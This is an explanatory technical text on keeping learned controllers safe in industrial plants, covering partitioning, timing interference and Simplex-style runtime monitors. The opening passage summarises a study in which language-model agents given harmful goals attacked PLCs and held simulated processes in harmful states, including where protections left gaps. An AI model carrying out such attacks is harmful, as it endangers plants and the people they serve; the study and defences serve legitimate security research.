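*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents with a harmful goal and network access to a PLC could push a process into a harmful state and keep it there. The tests used four commercial PLCs from different makers, each connected in turn to four simulated processes, one of them a single tank. Five models attempted each combination three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each agent received a description of the process and the harmful objective, but not the PLC's protocol or program. Success was judged from independent recordings, not from the agents' own claims.

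The agents held the process in the harmful state for the required 30 seconds in 75 of the 240 runs, or 31 per cent. The most successful model, GPT 5.5, did so in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once with every combination of PLC and process. The other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15 runs.

Most of the failures occurred at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never managed to read valid data from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not sustain the harmful state, often because the control program counteracted the change. The first type of failure disappeared when the team replaced the different PLCs with software versions that shared one common protocol. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60 of those runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the real PLCs. An unusual protocol therefore slows an agent down but does not replace a password or a firewall.

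The single-tank test shows that a protection that acts only at an extreme leaves room for harm below its threshold. The harmful state began at 85 per cent full, but the automatic protection acted only at 90 per cent. Agents achieved their objective in 25 of the 34 runs in which they changed a relevant value.

These figures do not measure the chance of a successful attack on a working plant, because the agents began with network access to PLCs that the team had deliberately left writable, no operators intervened, and the physical processes were simulated. The agents also received their harmful goal directly, so the experiment does not show how often injected text could make a plant's own agent attack the plant. An agent hijacked this way would probably have an easier start than those in the test, because its owner would already have set up its connection and told it what each value means.

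Zhou and colleagues suggest several defences but have not yet tested them. The plant should check each change against its current state and operating mode, and its safety functions should not depend on values that an ordinary connection can alter. They also recommend separating access to detailed monitoring data from permission to make changes. In a comparison on two of the PLCs and three of the processes, more detailed process data raised agents' success rate from 44 to 64 per cent among runs that had changed a relevant value.

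An agent that only advises can have detailed data without permission to act, but a learned controller needs both readings and a way to act.

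## Can a learned component share a computer with critical software?

If a small program in the PLC checks the learned controller's commands, the controller must not be able to overwrite that program or keep it from running. This is fairly easy to ensure with separate computers, as in the tank's zone plan, but suppliers now sell machines that run both. A virtual PLC is a PLC implemented as software on an industrial server, and the carmaker Audi already uses one in production (Dietrich, 2026, *Virtual Control Systems For Real World Applications*). Siemens, which makes Audi's virtual PLC, presents it in slides (2024) as an app for the same platform that hosts the company's software for running neural networks. CODESYS (2025), a maker of control software, also offers a safety controller that runs on standard hardware and is certified to SIL 3.

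### Partitioning in space and time

Aircraft designers faced a similar question in the 1990s. Each flight function, such as the autopilot, traditionally had its own computers, so a fault in one function rarely reached another. Sharing computers would save weight, power and maintenance, but would also give faults new ways to spread. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, requires a shared computer to confine faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every program has its own processor, devices and communication lines. Otherwise, he argues, every program on the machine needs as much assurance as the most critical one. Nobody can yet provide that much assurance for most neural networks.

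Partitioning in space means one program cannot change another's code or private data, or command its devices. The usual tool is the memory management unit, a part of the processor that checks every address a program uses against a table. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the table. Rushby cites the Phobos 1 spacecraft, lost after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

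Devices such as disks, network cards and graphics processors (GPUs) bypass this check when they read and write memory themselves, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A faulty program could make such a device overwrite the monitor's memory, so the hardware also has to restrict the addresses that the device can reach.

Partitioning in time means that one program cannot affect the service that another gets from shared hardware. The kernel sets a timer before it starts a program and takes the processor back when the timer runs out. In one of Rushby's examples, a program gets 20 ms of every 100 ms. His definition also covers how well the hardware performs during those 20 ms, which is much harder to guarantee than the amount of time.

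Under the avionics standard ARINC 653, each partition runs in its own time windows within a fixed, repeating cycle, and partitions exchange data only through channels that the system's designers have configured. But the standard mainly defines how programs and the operating system interact. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a warning that compliance does not by itself assure robust partitioning. A plant owner would still need evidence that the particular computer keeps its partitions isolated.

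### What a proven kernel guarantees

This separation depends on the kernel. Intel's demonstration *CODESYS Virtual PLC + SIL3 SoftSafety on OnLogic HX521* runs several virtual PLCs in Linux containers, so their separation relies on a kernel with millions of lines of code. A separation kernel does little except keep partitions apart and pass permitted messages between them, so it can be small enough to verify by mathematical proof.

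The best-known proven kernel is seL4. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification says. On some platforms, according to the seL4 project, they have also proved that a correctly configured system prevents programs from reading or writing data without authority. Because the proof concerns the kernel and holds for any program that runs on it, the tank's learned controller would be unable to alter the monitor's memory in such a system, whatever the controller's weights contain.

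seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proof. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code must also be correct. The developers have reviewed this code by hand but have not proved it correct.

The assumption about DMA matters most for a machine that runs neural networks. The proof holds only if DMA devices are absent or do not misbehave, and the seL4 project says that the drivers for such devices must themselves be formally verified. GPU drivers are large and often secret, so a plant owner is unlikely to be able to verify one. Many processors have a second checking unit that restricts the addresses a device can reach, but according to the seL4 project, the verified configurations for 64-bit Arm and Intel-type processors leave this unit out. Switching it on is probably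 still wise, but the owner then relies partly on code outside the proof. Coverage also differs between platforms, so the owner has to check the current list for the exact processor.

The proof also does not cover execution time, according to System Knowledge, an unsigned reference site, so a monitor whose memory is perfectly protected can still finish too late. The site adds that the original proof covered a single processor core and that work on several cores is still incomplete.

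### A schedule for the tank

Suppose the owner replaces the PLC and the learned controller's computer with one machine that updates the valve every 100 ms instead of every second.

| Window | Program | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 ms | Input | Read level, outflow and valve position |
| 10–70 ms | Neural network | Compute the requested opening |
| 70–80 ms | Monitor | Accept the request or use the baseline controller's command |
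| 80–90 ms | Output | Send the chosen command to the valve |
| 90–100 ms | None | Spare |

If the network has not finished at 70 ms, the kernel stops it and starts the monitor. The monitor finds no request with the current cycle's number, so it uses the command from the baseline controller, a simple conventional controller in the same partition. Without the number, the monitor could use an old request as if it were new. In the next cycle, the kernel should restart the network from the beginning, because if the network resumed, it would finish a request based on readings from the previous cycle.

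The monitor takes at most 6 ms when engineers test it alone, which fits within its 10 ms window. The owner then adds a language model that summarises maintenance notes, and runs it on the machine's GPU. The program that controls the language model runs only in the network's window, but the kernel's timer stops only the processor, so the GPU continues with the work it has already received. The GPU and the processor share the same memory. If the GPU's memory traffic doubles the monitor's running time to 12 ms, the kernel stops the monitor at 80 ms, before it has approved anything, even though every program kept to its window.

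If the output program repeats the last approved command after a missed check, the inlet may stay fully open. With the outlet shut, the level then rises by 0.5 mm per cycle, so a single missed check is harmless. But if the language model runs without a break, the level can climb to the trip's threshold. A safer output program would close the inlet after three missed checks in a row, but it would also interrupt the water supply whenever the monitor is slow for harmless reasons.

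### How large is the interference?

A doubling is realistic. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran typical robot tasks, such as mapping obstacles, on the processor of a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer whose processor and GPU share memory. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when the GPU was running a language model. At those ratios, the tank's monitor would need between 10.2 and 15 ms, so even the smallest of these slowdowns would make it late.

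The two researchers traced the slowdown to slower memory reads. While the GPU was streaming data, a single read took 284 nanoseconds on average instead of 126, although the processor did not have to go to memory more often. A calculation that used no memory kept its full speed. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the language model did not slow the robot tasks.

These tasks are a harsher test than a monitor would face, because some move hundreds of megabytes each time they run. A monitor that only compares the tank's level with a limit would fit in the processor core's private cache, a small, fast memory that other cores do not use. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) tested three types of Arm board and found no interference from other cores when a program and its data fit in this cache. The private caches on those boards hold about half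 a megabyte at most. A monitor that simulates the tank many times before each decision might need more, which is a good reason to keep the monitor simple.

Interference can also come from ordinary programs on other cores. Engineers usually measure it by timing a program alone and then alongside stress programs, which read or write memory as heavily as possible. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, from 2026, describes this procedure and reports the ratio of the two times. Pradhan and colleagues found that the ratio varies greatly between boards. Under the same kind of heavy memory writes, an image-tracking program took up to 1.59 times as long on one board but 1.04 times as long on another.

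### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to divide the shared cache, so that a busy program cannot push out another program's data. This reduced the slowdown in most of the tests by Pradhan and colleagues. But when they gave the tracking program only a quarter of the cache on the worse board, its slowdown rose from 1.59 to 2.8. With half the cache it was 1.63, slightly worse than with no division. Programs still compete for main memory, and they use it more when they have less cache.

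Dividing the GPU helps less than one might expect. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) compared methods for isolating two neural networks on one GPU. Isolation worked well on a data-centre GPU whose hardware can divide both its computing units and its memory, although splitting it equally left one of its seven sections unused. The small Jetson computers they tested, which are closer to what a plant would install, could reserve computing units for each network but not memory. Zhang and Ma found that cutting the language model from 48 computing units to 8 did very little to protect the processor's tasks.

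The slowdown also depends on which programs run together. In *PairSight* (2026), the slowdown of the same neural-network operation ranged from almost nothing to more than a factor of two, depending on what ran beside it, even with the same computing units reserved for it. A timing test run beside one language model is therefore weak evidence of the timing beside another. If the owner updates any large model on the machine, engineers have to repeat the monitor's timing tests, even though the monitor has not changed.

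A command to pause the GPU may take effect too late to protect other tasks. When Zhang and Ma used the pause command of a standard program for running language models, the worst-affected task still missed 84.8 per cent of its deadlines. The command took effect only after the model had finished its current pass through all its layers, which took about 70 ms for one word fragment and 285 ms for one image. Rushby warned of this kind of problem in 1999. A program can leave a device running after its turn ends, and the device then competes with the next program.

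Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, submits a few layers at a time and holds back the rest if they would make a processor task late. It kept missed deadlines within their target of 2 per cent in every setting they tested, and in one detailed comparison the language model ran at 90 per cent of the speed it had with the ordinary pause command. A limit of 2 per cent may suit a robot, but at the tank, with ten checks a second, it would allow over 17,000 late checks a day. The scheduler also occupies a processor core and consists of about 16,000 lines of code, all of which the monitor would depend on to run on time.

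The tank's owner could use a simpler version of the same idea by moving the spare 10 ms so that it falls between the network and the monitor. If the language model submitted one operation at a time, the GPU could finish it before the monitor started, because the longest operation Zhang and Ma recorded while a model was generating text took 8.4 ms. But that is only the longest they observed, and long documents make some operations much slower. Reading a text of about 16,000 word fragments moved nearly 19 times the model's size through memory, compared with about one times its size for a short question.

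Alternatively, the owner could give the spare time to the monitor. Its window would then last 20 ms, enough even for a slowdown of 2.5. To rely on this, the owner has to show that the slowdown never exceeds 3.3, and measurements cannot show that. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures*, also from 2026, notes that aviation guidance calls for the "maximum credible interference", while practice often relies on measurement or pessimistic guesses. It instead derives a mathematical bound and a workload that reaches it. The bound applies only to hardware that meets the stated conditions, and somebody has to establish that separately for each processor. This may be impossible for a commercial chip with a GPU and undocumented memory arbitration.

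### One machine, two machines or a hardwired trip

The owner can avoid much of this work by giving the monitor its own computer. The table compares that arrangement with a shared computer and with a trip that uses no computer, such as the supply pump's float and relay.

| Arrangement | What the learned controller and the protection still share | Evidence the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with partitions | Processor, memory, kernel, power supply, administrator accounts | Proof or certification of the kernel as configured; limits on every DMA device; a worst-case time for the monitor beside any permitted program |
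| Two machines with a narrow link | The link, the level reading, perhaps power and engineering tools | Tests of the receiving program with false, late, damaged and excessive messages; a worst-case time for the monitor alone |
| Hardwired trip | The tank and its pipes, perhaps maintenance staff | Failure rates of the parts, regular tests, an assessment of common causes |

If the learned controller and the monitor run on separate machines, the controller can use all its own memory and processor time without slowing the monitor. The link between them should carry only a short, fixed-length message containing the requested opening, a cycle number and a checksum. A faulty controller could still disrupt the monitor by flooding it with messages if each one interrupts the monitor's computer. Rushby points out that even noting an interruption takes processor time. The monitor should therefore look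 for one message per cycle and ignore the rest.

This arrangement needs a second computer, which is less of a drawback in a plant than in an aircraft, where it adds weight. A waterworks that already owns a PLC can keep it. Using one machine is easier to justify where the learned software only gives advice, or where a late check would spoil a batch without endangering anyone.

Moving the trip onto the shared machine as well is a much bigger step. CODESYS bases its safety controller on a technique that *Virtual safety controller according to IEC 61508 SIL3 without hardware binding* calls a coded channel. The program calculates with specially encoded numbers, so a hardware fault or a stray write to memory very probably produces an invalid result. The controller can then bring the plant to a safe state. This makes ordinary hardware usable for safety functions without depending on perfect partitioning.

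However, the certificate doesn't establish that two protections in a particular plant are independent, because it covers only the product. The tank meets its overflow target only if at most about 1 in 200 control failures have a cause that also disables the trip. A crash of the whole machine need not count against this limit, since the spring can close the second valve when the signal stops. But an attacker with the machine's administrator account might be able to replace both the controller and the trip, and nobody has a failure rate for such an attack.

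A relay has no such account, and no language model can slow it down. But it acts only at a fixed level, so the plant still needs the monitor to catch harmful commands issued while the tank is below that level. The tank's owner would do best to keep the trip separately wired, leave the monitor and the baseline controller in the PLC, and run the neural network on its own machine.

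## How can a runtime monitor let an unverified controller act safely?

The overflow calculation for the tank holds only if the learned controller causes no more demands on the trip than the owner assumed, and nobody can tell from its weights how many it will cause. The owner can get around this problem with a runtime monitor, a simple checker that decides at each step whether the PLC may carry out the controller's command. If the monitor works, a wrong command never raises the level as far as the trip. The remaining demands come from sensors, valves and the PLC, whose failure rates engineers know much better.

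### The Simplex architecture

Many runtime monitors for control systems follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance and a high-assurance subsystem. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to test newly designed controllers on safety-critical equipment.

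The unverified learned controller normally runs the plant, while a baseline controller simple enough for engineers to analyse stands by. The monitor switches control to the baseline controller before the plant leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant safe.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot prove anything about a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if a small piece of verified code allows it only to rearrange the list, checks that the result is in order, and sets a time limit. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The output is then always correct, no matter how the fast sorting is done.

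Valve commands are harder to check, because no quick test shows whether an opening of 60 per cent is correct. Sha's solution is to check what the command would do to the plant. The monitor rejects any command that might leave the plant unable to recover and accepts all others, including poor ones.

Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

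Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes. They also note that a safe monitor is easy to build, since it can always use the baseline controller. It is harder to leave the learned controller in charge for as long as possible without ever switching to the baseline too late.

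### The safety argument

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give definitions that make the argument short. Let *s* be the state of the plant, *a* the learned controller's command and β(*s*) the baseline controller's command. The function *f* gives the state at the next decision. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and has this property:

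if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

The monitor must switch to the baseline controller whenever *f*(*s*, *a*) lies outside *R*.

Suppose the plant is in *R* at one decision. If the monitor accepts *a*, the next state is in *R*, because the monitor has checked that it is. If the monitor rejects *a*, the baseline controller acts, and the next state is in *R* by the definition of *R*. A plant that starts in *R* is therefore in *R* at every decision, and since *R* contains no unsafe states, the plant is safe at every decision. A real plant also moves between decisions, so the check has to rule out unsafe states during the interval as well.

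The argument does not depend on how the learned controller chooses *a*, so the conclusion would still hold if an attacker or a random-number generator supplied the commands.

Building the monitor mostly means finding *R* and checking the next state. For simple plants, Nesti and colleagues recommend methods from stability theory, which always give a region inside the true *R*. Where the equations are too complicated, engineers can set a safety envelope, such as a maximum speed, but they must justify it separately. Phan and colleagues list three ways to check the next state. The monitor can shrink *R* by the most the state can change in one step, simulate the proposed command for one step, or compute every state the plant could reach in that step.

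### The switching level at the tank

Suppose the tank's monitor decides only every 10 seconds, and its baseline controller responds to a high level by closing the inlet valve. The valve closes evenly over 20 seconds, and the level sensor may be wrong by up to 0.03 m. In the worst case the outlet is shut and the inlet fully open, so the level rises by 5 mm a second, or 0.05 m before the next decision. While the valve closes, it passes half its full flow on average, which adds another 0.05 m.

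| Quantity | Metres |
|---|---|
| Limit on the true level | 3.80 |
| Rise before the next decision | −0.05 |
| Rise while the valve closes | −0.05 |
| Sensor error | −0.03 |
| The learned controller keeps control only below a reading of | 3.67 |

If the sensor reads just under 3.67 m, the true level may be just under 3.70 m. Ten seconds later the true level is just under 3.75 m, and the sensor reads about 3.72 m or more. The monitor switches, the valve closes, and the level stops just under 3.80 m.

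The owner's rule of returning to non-AI control at 3.6 m therefore leaves enough time. The PLC's separate cut-off at 3.85 m does not always leave enough, because if the valve is fully open when it starts to close, the level still reaches 3.90 m, where the trip acts. Speeding up decisions to one a second would help a little, by letting the learned controller keep control up to a reading of 3.715 m.

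This calculation ignores the learned controller's actual command. A monitor that takes it into account can intervene less. Let *w* be the larger of the valve's present opening and the requested one, as a fraction of fully open. The level then rises by at most 0.05*w* before the next decision. It rises by at most 0.05*w*² while the valve closes, since a partly open valve passes less water and also needs less time to close. The monitor can accept the command if

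reading + 0.03 + 0.05*w* + 0.05*w*² < 3.80.

With the valve fully open, the threshold is again 3.67 m. At 20 per cent open, it is about 3.76 m, so the learned controller can keep slowly topping up a nearly full tank. But the monitor now depends on the valve-position measurement as well as the level measurement.

Both versions of the monitor fail if the level sensor reads 0.5 m low. The tank overflows at 4.0 m, when the sensor shows only 3.5 m, but the simpler monitor wouldn't switch until the sensor showed 3.67 m, at a true level of 4.17 m. Every check before the overflow passes. The reasoning from one decision to the next is still valid, but it depends on the sensor error being at most 0.03 m. The baseline controller wouldn't help either if it used the same reading. Preventing an overflow then depends on the alarm and the trip, which have their own sensors, so the monitor cannot replace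 either.

### Checking a stored plan

The original Simplex architecture requires proof that the baseline controller works throughout the recoverable region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no direct method exists for creating such a controller and its monitor when the plant's equations are nonlinear. Their version needs no proof about either controller because the monitor always keeps a backup plan that it has already checked.

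At each step, the learned controller proposes a command. The baseline controller, which may itself be a neural network, adds more commands to complete the plan. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if the plant stays safe throughout, including while repeating the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one, and the plant carries out the new plan's first command. If the monitor rejects the plan or takes too long to check it, the plant carries out the next command of the stored plan.

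Suppose the tank's sensor reads 3.65 m and the learned controller requests a fully open valve. The baseline controller extends this request into a plan to open the valve for 10 seconds and then close it. The level could reach 3.65 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 3.78 m, so the monitor accepts the plan. Ten seconds later, the sensor reads 3.70 m and the learned controller repeats its request. The new plan could raise the level to 3.83 m, so the monitor rejects it and carries out the next command of the old plan, which closes the valve.

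The proof is again by induction. The monitor begins with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result about usefulness. The learned controller's commands always take effect if they are always recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

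They tested the design on simulated robots and aircraft. Twelve robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The monitor fell back on its stored plan ten times. All twelve arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. For a group of seven robots, checking a plan against all possible measurement errors took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 0.3 seconds between decisions.

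The aircraft tests used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. All the aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, and the monitor had to keep them 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
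| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours than the monitor did, because the monitor intervened only when it had to.

The result for 15 aircraft is impressive, but a margin of half a foot leaves no room for measurement error, and the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the monitor's model predicted. Computing time is also an obstacle. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated 15 in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Parallel processors would let it look further ahead. When a check runs out of time, the stored plan replaces the learned controller and keeps the aircraft safe.

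### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex architecture, once the baseline controller took over, it kept control until somebody re-enabled the unverified controller. At the tank, the owner could lose the learned controller's benefits for the rest of the night after one brief mistake. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, automatically returns control to the neural network and retrains it after its mistakes.

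Returning control to the learned controller does not weaken the safety argument, because the monitor still checks every command. But if control returns too early, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this can make a plant unstable. Phan and colleagues therefore return control only when a simulation predicts no new switch for some time, or when the plant is well away from the switching boundary. At the tank, the monitor could wait for a level reading below 3.4 m. The learned controller would then keep control for at least 40 seconds, even with the inlet fully open and the outlet shut.

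While the baseline controller runs the plant, the network keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region.

One test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its baseline controller began by braking. A rover with speed *v* and maximum braking *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, so its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than this plus a fixed margin. At full speed, the braking distance was 0.2 m and the margin was 0.21 m. The monitor switched to the baseline controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. The team then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points.

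| Outcome per 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

The network improved more from retraining on its own mistakes than from three million extra steps of ordinary training. But eight runs in 1,000 still produced an unrecoverable command, so the rover needed the monitor.

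The second test simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The baseline controller could only switch the insulin pump off, because nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The team deliberately under-trained the network, and it made unrecoverable proposals in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it made none. This shows that retraining can repair a bad controller, but it is weaker evidence about finding rare faults in a controller that already works well.

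Phan and colleagues also found a problem with training behind a monitor. In an inverted pendulum test, they replaced each unrecoverable command with the baseline controller's command and let the network learn only from the replacement. The resulting networks proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that had been penalized for such commands proposed none. A controller that never learns from its own mistakes may come to depend on the monitor without anyone noticing, so engineers should count how often the monitor intervenes.

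The safety argument still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the controller's weights, but the owner's tests of the old version don't apply to the new one.

### Correcting the command

A shield changes the learned controller's command only as far as safety requires, whereas switching to the baseline controller discards the command completely. Phan and colleagues describe shields that software derives from a formal safety rule and a description of the plant. These shields work on a finite number of states and actions, so an engineer would first have to divide the tank's level into bands and the valve's opening into steps. The shield would then look up which openings are permitted in the current band and replace the learned controller's choice if it is forbidden.

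A control barrier function does the same job for continuous quantities. The filter chooses the command *u* that is closest to the learned controller's proposal *u*ₗ, in other words the one that minimises ‖*u* − *u*ₗ‖, subject to

∇*h*(*x*)ᵀ *f*(*x*, *u*) + σ(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

- *x* is the state of the plant.
- *h*(*x*) is the barrier function, which measures the safety margin. It is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive elsewhere.
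- *f*(*x*, *u*) here means the rate at which each part of the state changes under the command *u*.
- ∇*h*(*x*) lists how much *h* changes per unit change in each part of the state. The superscript ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied item by item and added up, which gives the rate at which the margin changes.
- σ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. It determines how fast the margin may shrink.

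The inequality allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large. The permitted rate of shrinkage approaches zero as the margin does, so the plant slows down before it reaches the limit.

For the tank, let *L* be the level and *h* = 3.8 − *L*. With the outlet shut, an opening *u* between 0 and 1 raises the level by 0.005*u* metres a second. If σ(*h*) = 0.02*h*, the margin may shrink by at most 2 per cent of its size each second, and the inequality becomes

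−0.005*u* + 0.02(3.8 − *L*) ≥ 0, or *u* ≤ 4(3.8 − *L*).

Allowing for the sensor error, the filter limits the opening to 4 × (3.77 − reading). At a reading of 3.67 m, the limit is 40 per cent, so a request for 30 per cent passes unchanged and a request for 60 per cent is reduced to 40. The switching monitor would have closed the valve completely at this level. But the filter starts limiting the valve at 3.52 m, where the switching monitor would still allow any opening.

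The factor 0.02 must be chosen carefully because the inequality applies to a plant whose controller reacts continuously. If the tank's valve stays at the same opening for 10 seconds, a factor of 0.02 uses up a fifth of the margin before the next decision. A factor of 0.1 could use up all of it, leaving none for the time the valve takes to close.

There may also be no command that satisfies all the filter's constraints. Suppose a second rule forbids the valve to close by more than 10 percentage points per decision, to protect the pipes from pressure surges. If the reading rises from 3.52 to 3.57 m, the ceiling falls from 100 to 80 per cent, and no command for a fully open valve can satisfy both rules. Mehmood and colleagues cite as an advantage of their stored plan that it is still available when the search for a new command fails.

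Other filters avoid some of the calculation but have weaker guarantees. The filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) prepares safe commands in advance and interpolates between them while the plant runs. Its guarantee covers only states near those in the training data, but a learned controller most needs a check in unfamiliar states outside that range.

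In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) use a second neural network as the filter. It estimates the cost of each command in a simulated polymer reactor and adjusts the learned controller's command to reduce that cost. Their tests showed that the correction can improve control. But the filter is also learned, and there is no proof that its low-cost commands are safe, so it cannot serve as the independent check at a trust boundary. The paper also notes that barrier-function methods often assume an accurate model of the plant.

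An owner can combine filtering and switching. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests restricting individual commands when a violation is local and transferring control when an assumption fails or uncertainty is too high. The tank's PLC could apply the ceiling described above and hand over to the baseline controller if the learned controller stopped responding.

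### What the guarantee assumes

All these designs require proofs about the plant and the monitor instead of the learned controller. Their guarantees depend on the assumptions in the table, which also shows how each assumption could fail at the tank with the switching level of 3.67 m.

| Assumption | At the tank | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The plant stays within the bounds of its model | Inflow of at most 0.05 cubic metres a second; valve closes in 20 seconds | A worn valve takes 40 seconds, and the level reaches 3.85 m |
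| Measurements are trustworthy | Level reading within 0.03 m | The sensor reads 0.5 m low, and the monitor never switches |
| The monitor and baseline controller run on time | One decision every 10 seconds | The monitor misses a decision, and the level reaches 3.85 m |
| A safe state exists and the plant can reach it | The level stops rising once the inlet is shut | Rainwater enters through a damaged roof |
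| No path leads around the monitor | Only checked commands move the inlet valve | A supplier's remote connection writes directly to the valve |

Engineers can test some of these assumptions much as they test the trip. They can time the valve every few months and measure the largest inflow after any change to the pump. If closing takes 25 seconds instead of 20, they have to lower the switching level by a little over 1 cm.

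Assumptions about other people's behaviour are harder to test. Musau and colleagues used a monitor on small racing cars that computed where the car could go and where its opponent might be. It assumed that the opponent would keep its speed and direction for a short time, so the prediction could be wrong if the opponent swerved. The tank's calculation doesn't need to predict what water users will do, because it assumes the worst case for the water level, which is that the outlet is shut. This makes the monitor more cautious than it usually needs to be.

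Bypassing the monitor is a particular concern when software can change itself. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one. A retraining program with write access to the monitor's thresholds would break that requirement.

Monitors of this kind cannot enforce some safety properties. Zheng and colleagues point out that a property may depend on something no sensor measures, on future events, or on a calculation that takes too long. For example, the tank's monitor can keep the water below 3.8 m, but without a suitable sensor it cannot check whether the water is fit to drink.

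### Plants that cannot simply stop

Even at the tank, closing the inlet is safe only for a while. If water is leaving at 0.04 cubic metres a second, a tank at 3.67 m runs dry in about 15 minutes. A baseline controller that only closes the inlet therefore prevents an overflow but soon cuts off the town's water. It should close the inlet first, then let a PID loop hold the level at 3.0 m once the risk of overflow has passed.

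The aircraft had a similar problem because they could not stop in mid-air. Their first stored plan had each one fly in a separate circle forever. In both cases the plant must keep operating in its safe state, and the engineers have to show that it can.

A power grid is harder still, because supply must always match consumption. Disconnecting a generator may protect it, but the others must then carry its load. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, which converts their output for the grid. The baseline was a droop controller, a conventional type that adjusts voltage and frequency as the load changes. When the monitor switched to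 the baseline, the panels kept supplying power.

The monitor had to keep the voltage within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The team used a barrier function *h* to prove that the droop controller was safe, then used the same function to decide when to switch. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated *ĥ*, an estimate of what *h* would be one step later under the proposed command. It switched if

*ĥ* − λ ≤ 0,

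where λ is the largest possible error in the estimate. It also switched if the state was so close to its operating bounds that it might cross them within one step.

To test whether the monitor switched too early, the team replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at an average of 492.1 volts, below the limit of 494.4 volts. The voltage would have passed the limit only about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, later, so switching early reduced performance only slightly.

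With the microgrid connected to the main grid, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller, and the monitor never had to intervene in those runs. The team also searched for small input changes that would make the network issue an unrecoverable command. They found them at a rate of at most 0.008 per cent, and the monitor switched in time.

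The bounded-model assumption held reasonably well in simulation. The simplified model behind the proof differed from the detailed simulator by at most 0.4 volts in the grid-connected case, and the monitor switched 2.3 volts before the limit. But a real microgrid could differ from the simulator by more. Communication with the neural network took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than one step, so its commands arrived a step late. The monitor and the droop controller ran inside the simulator and did not have this delay.

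The model also has to change when the grid does. Damare and colleagues derived a separate barrier function for each of three arrangements of the microgrid, and left out runs in which the battery switched between charging and discharging. When they disconnected the diesel generator during a run, the neural network kept the voltage on target. This is good evidence about the network, but a proof for a microgrid with three power sources does not automatically apply when only two are connected.

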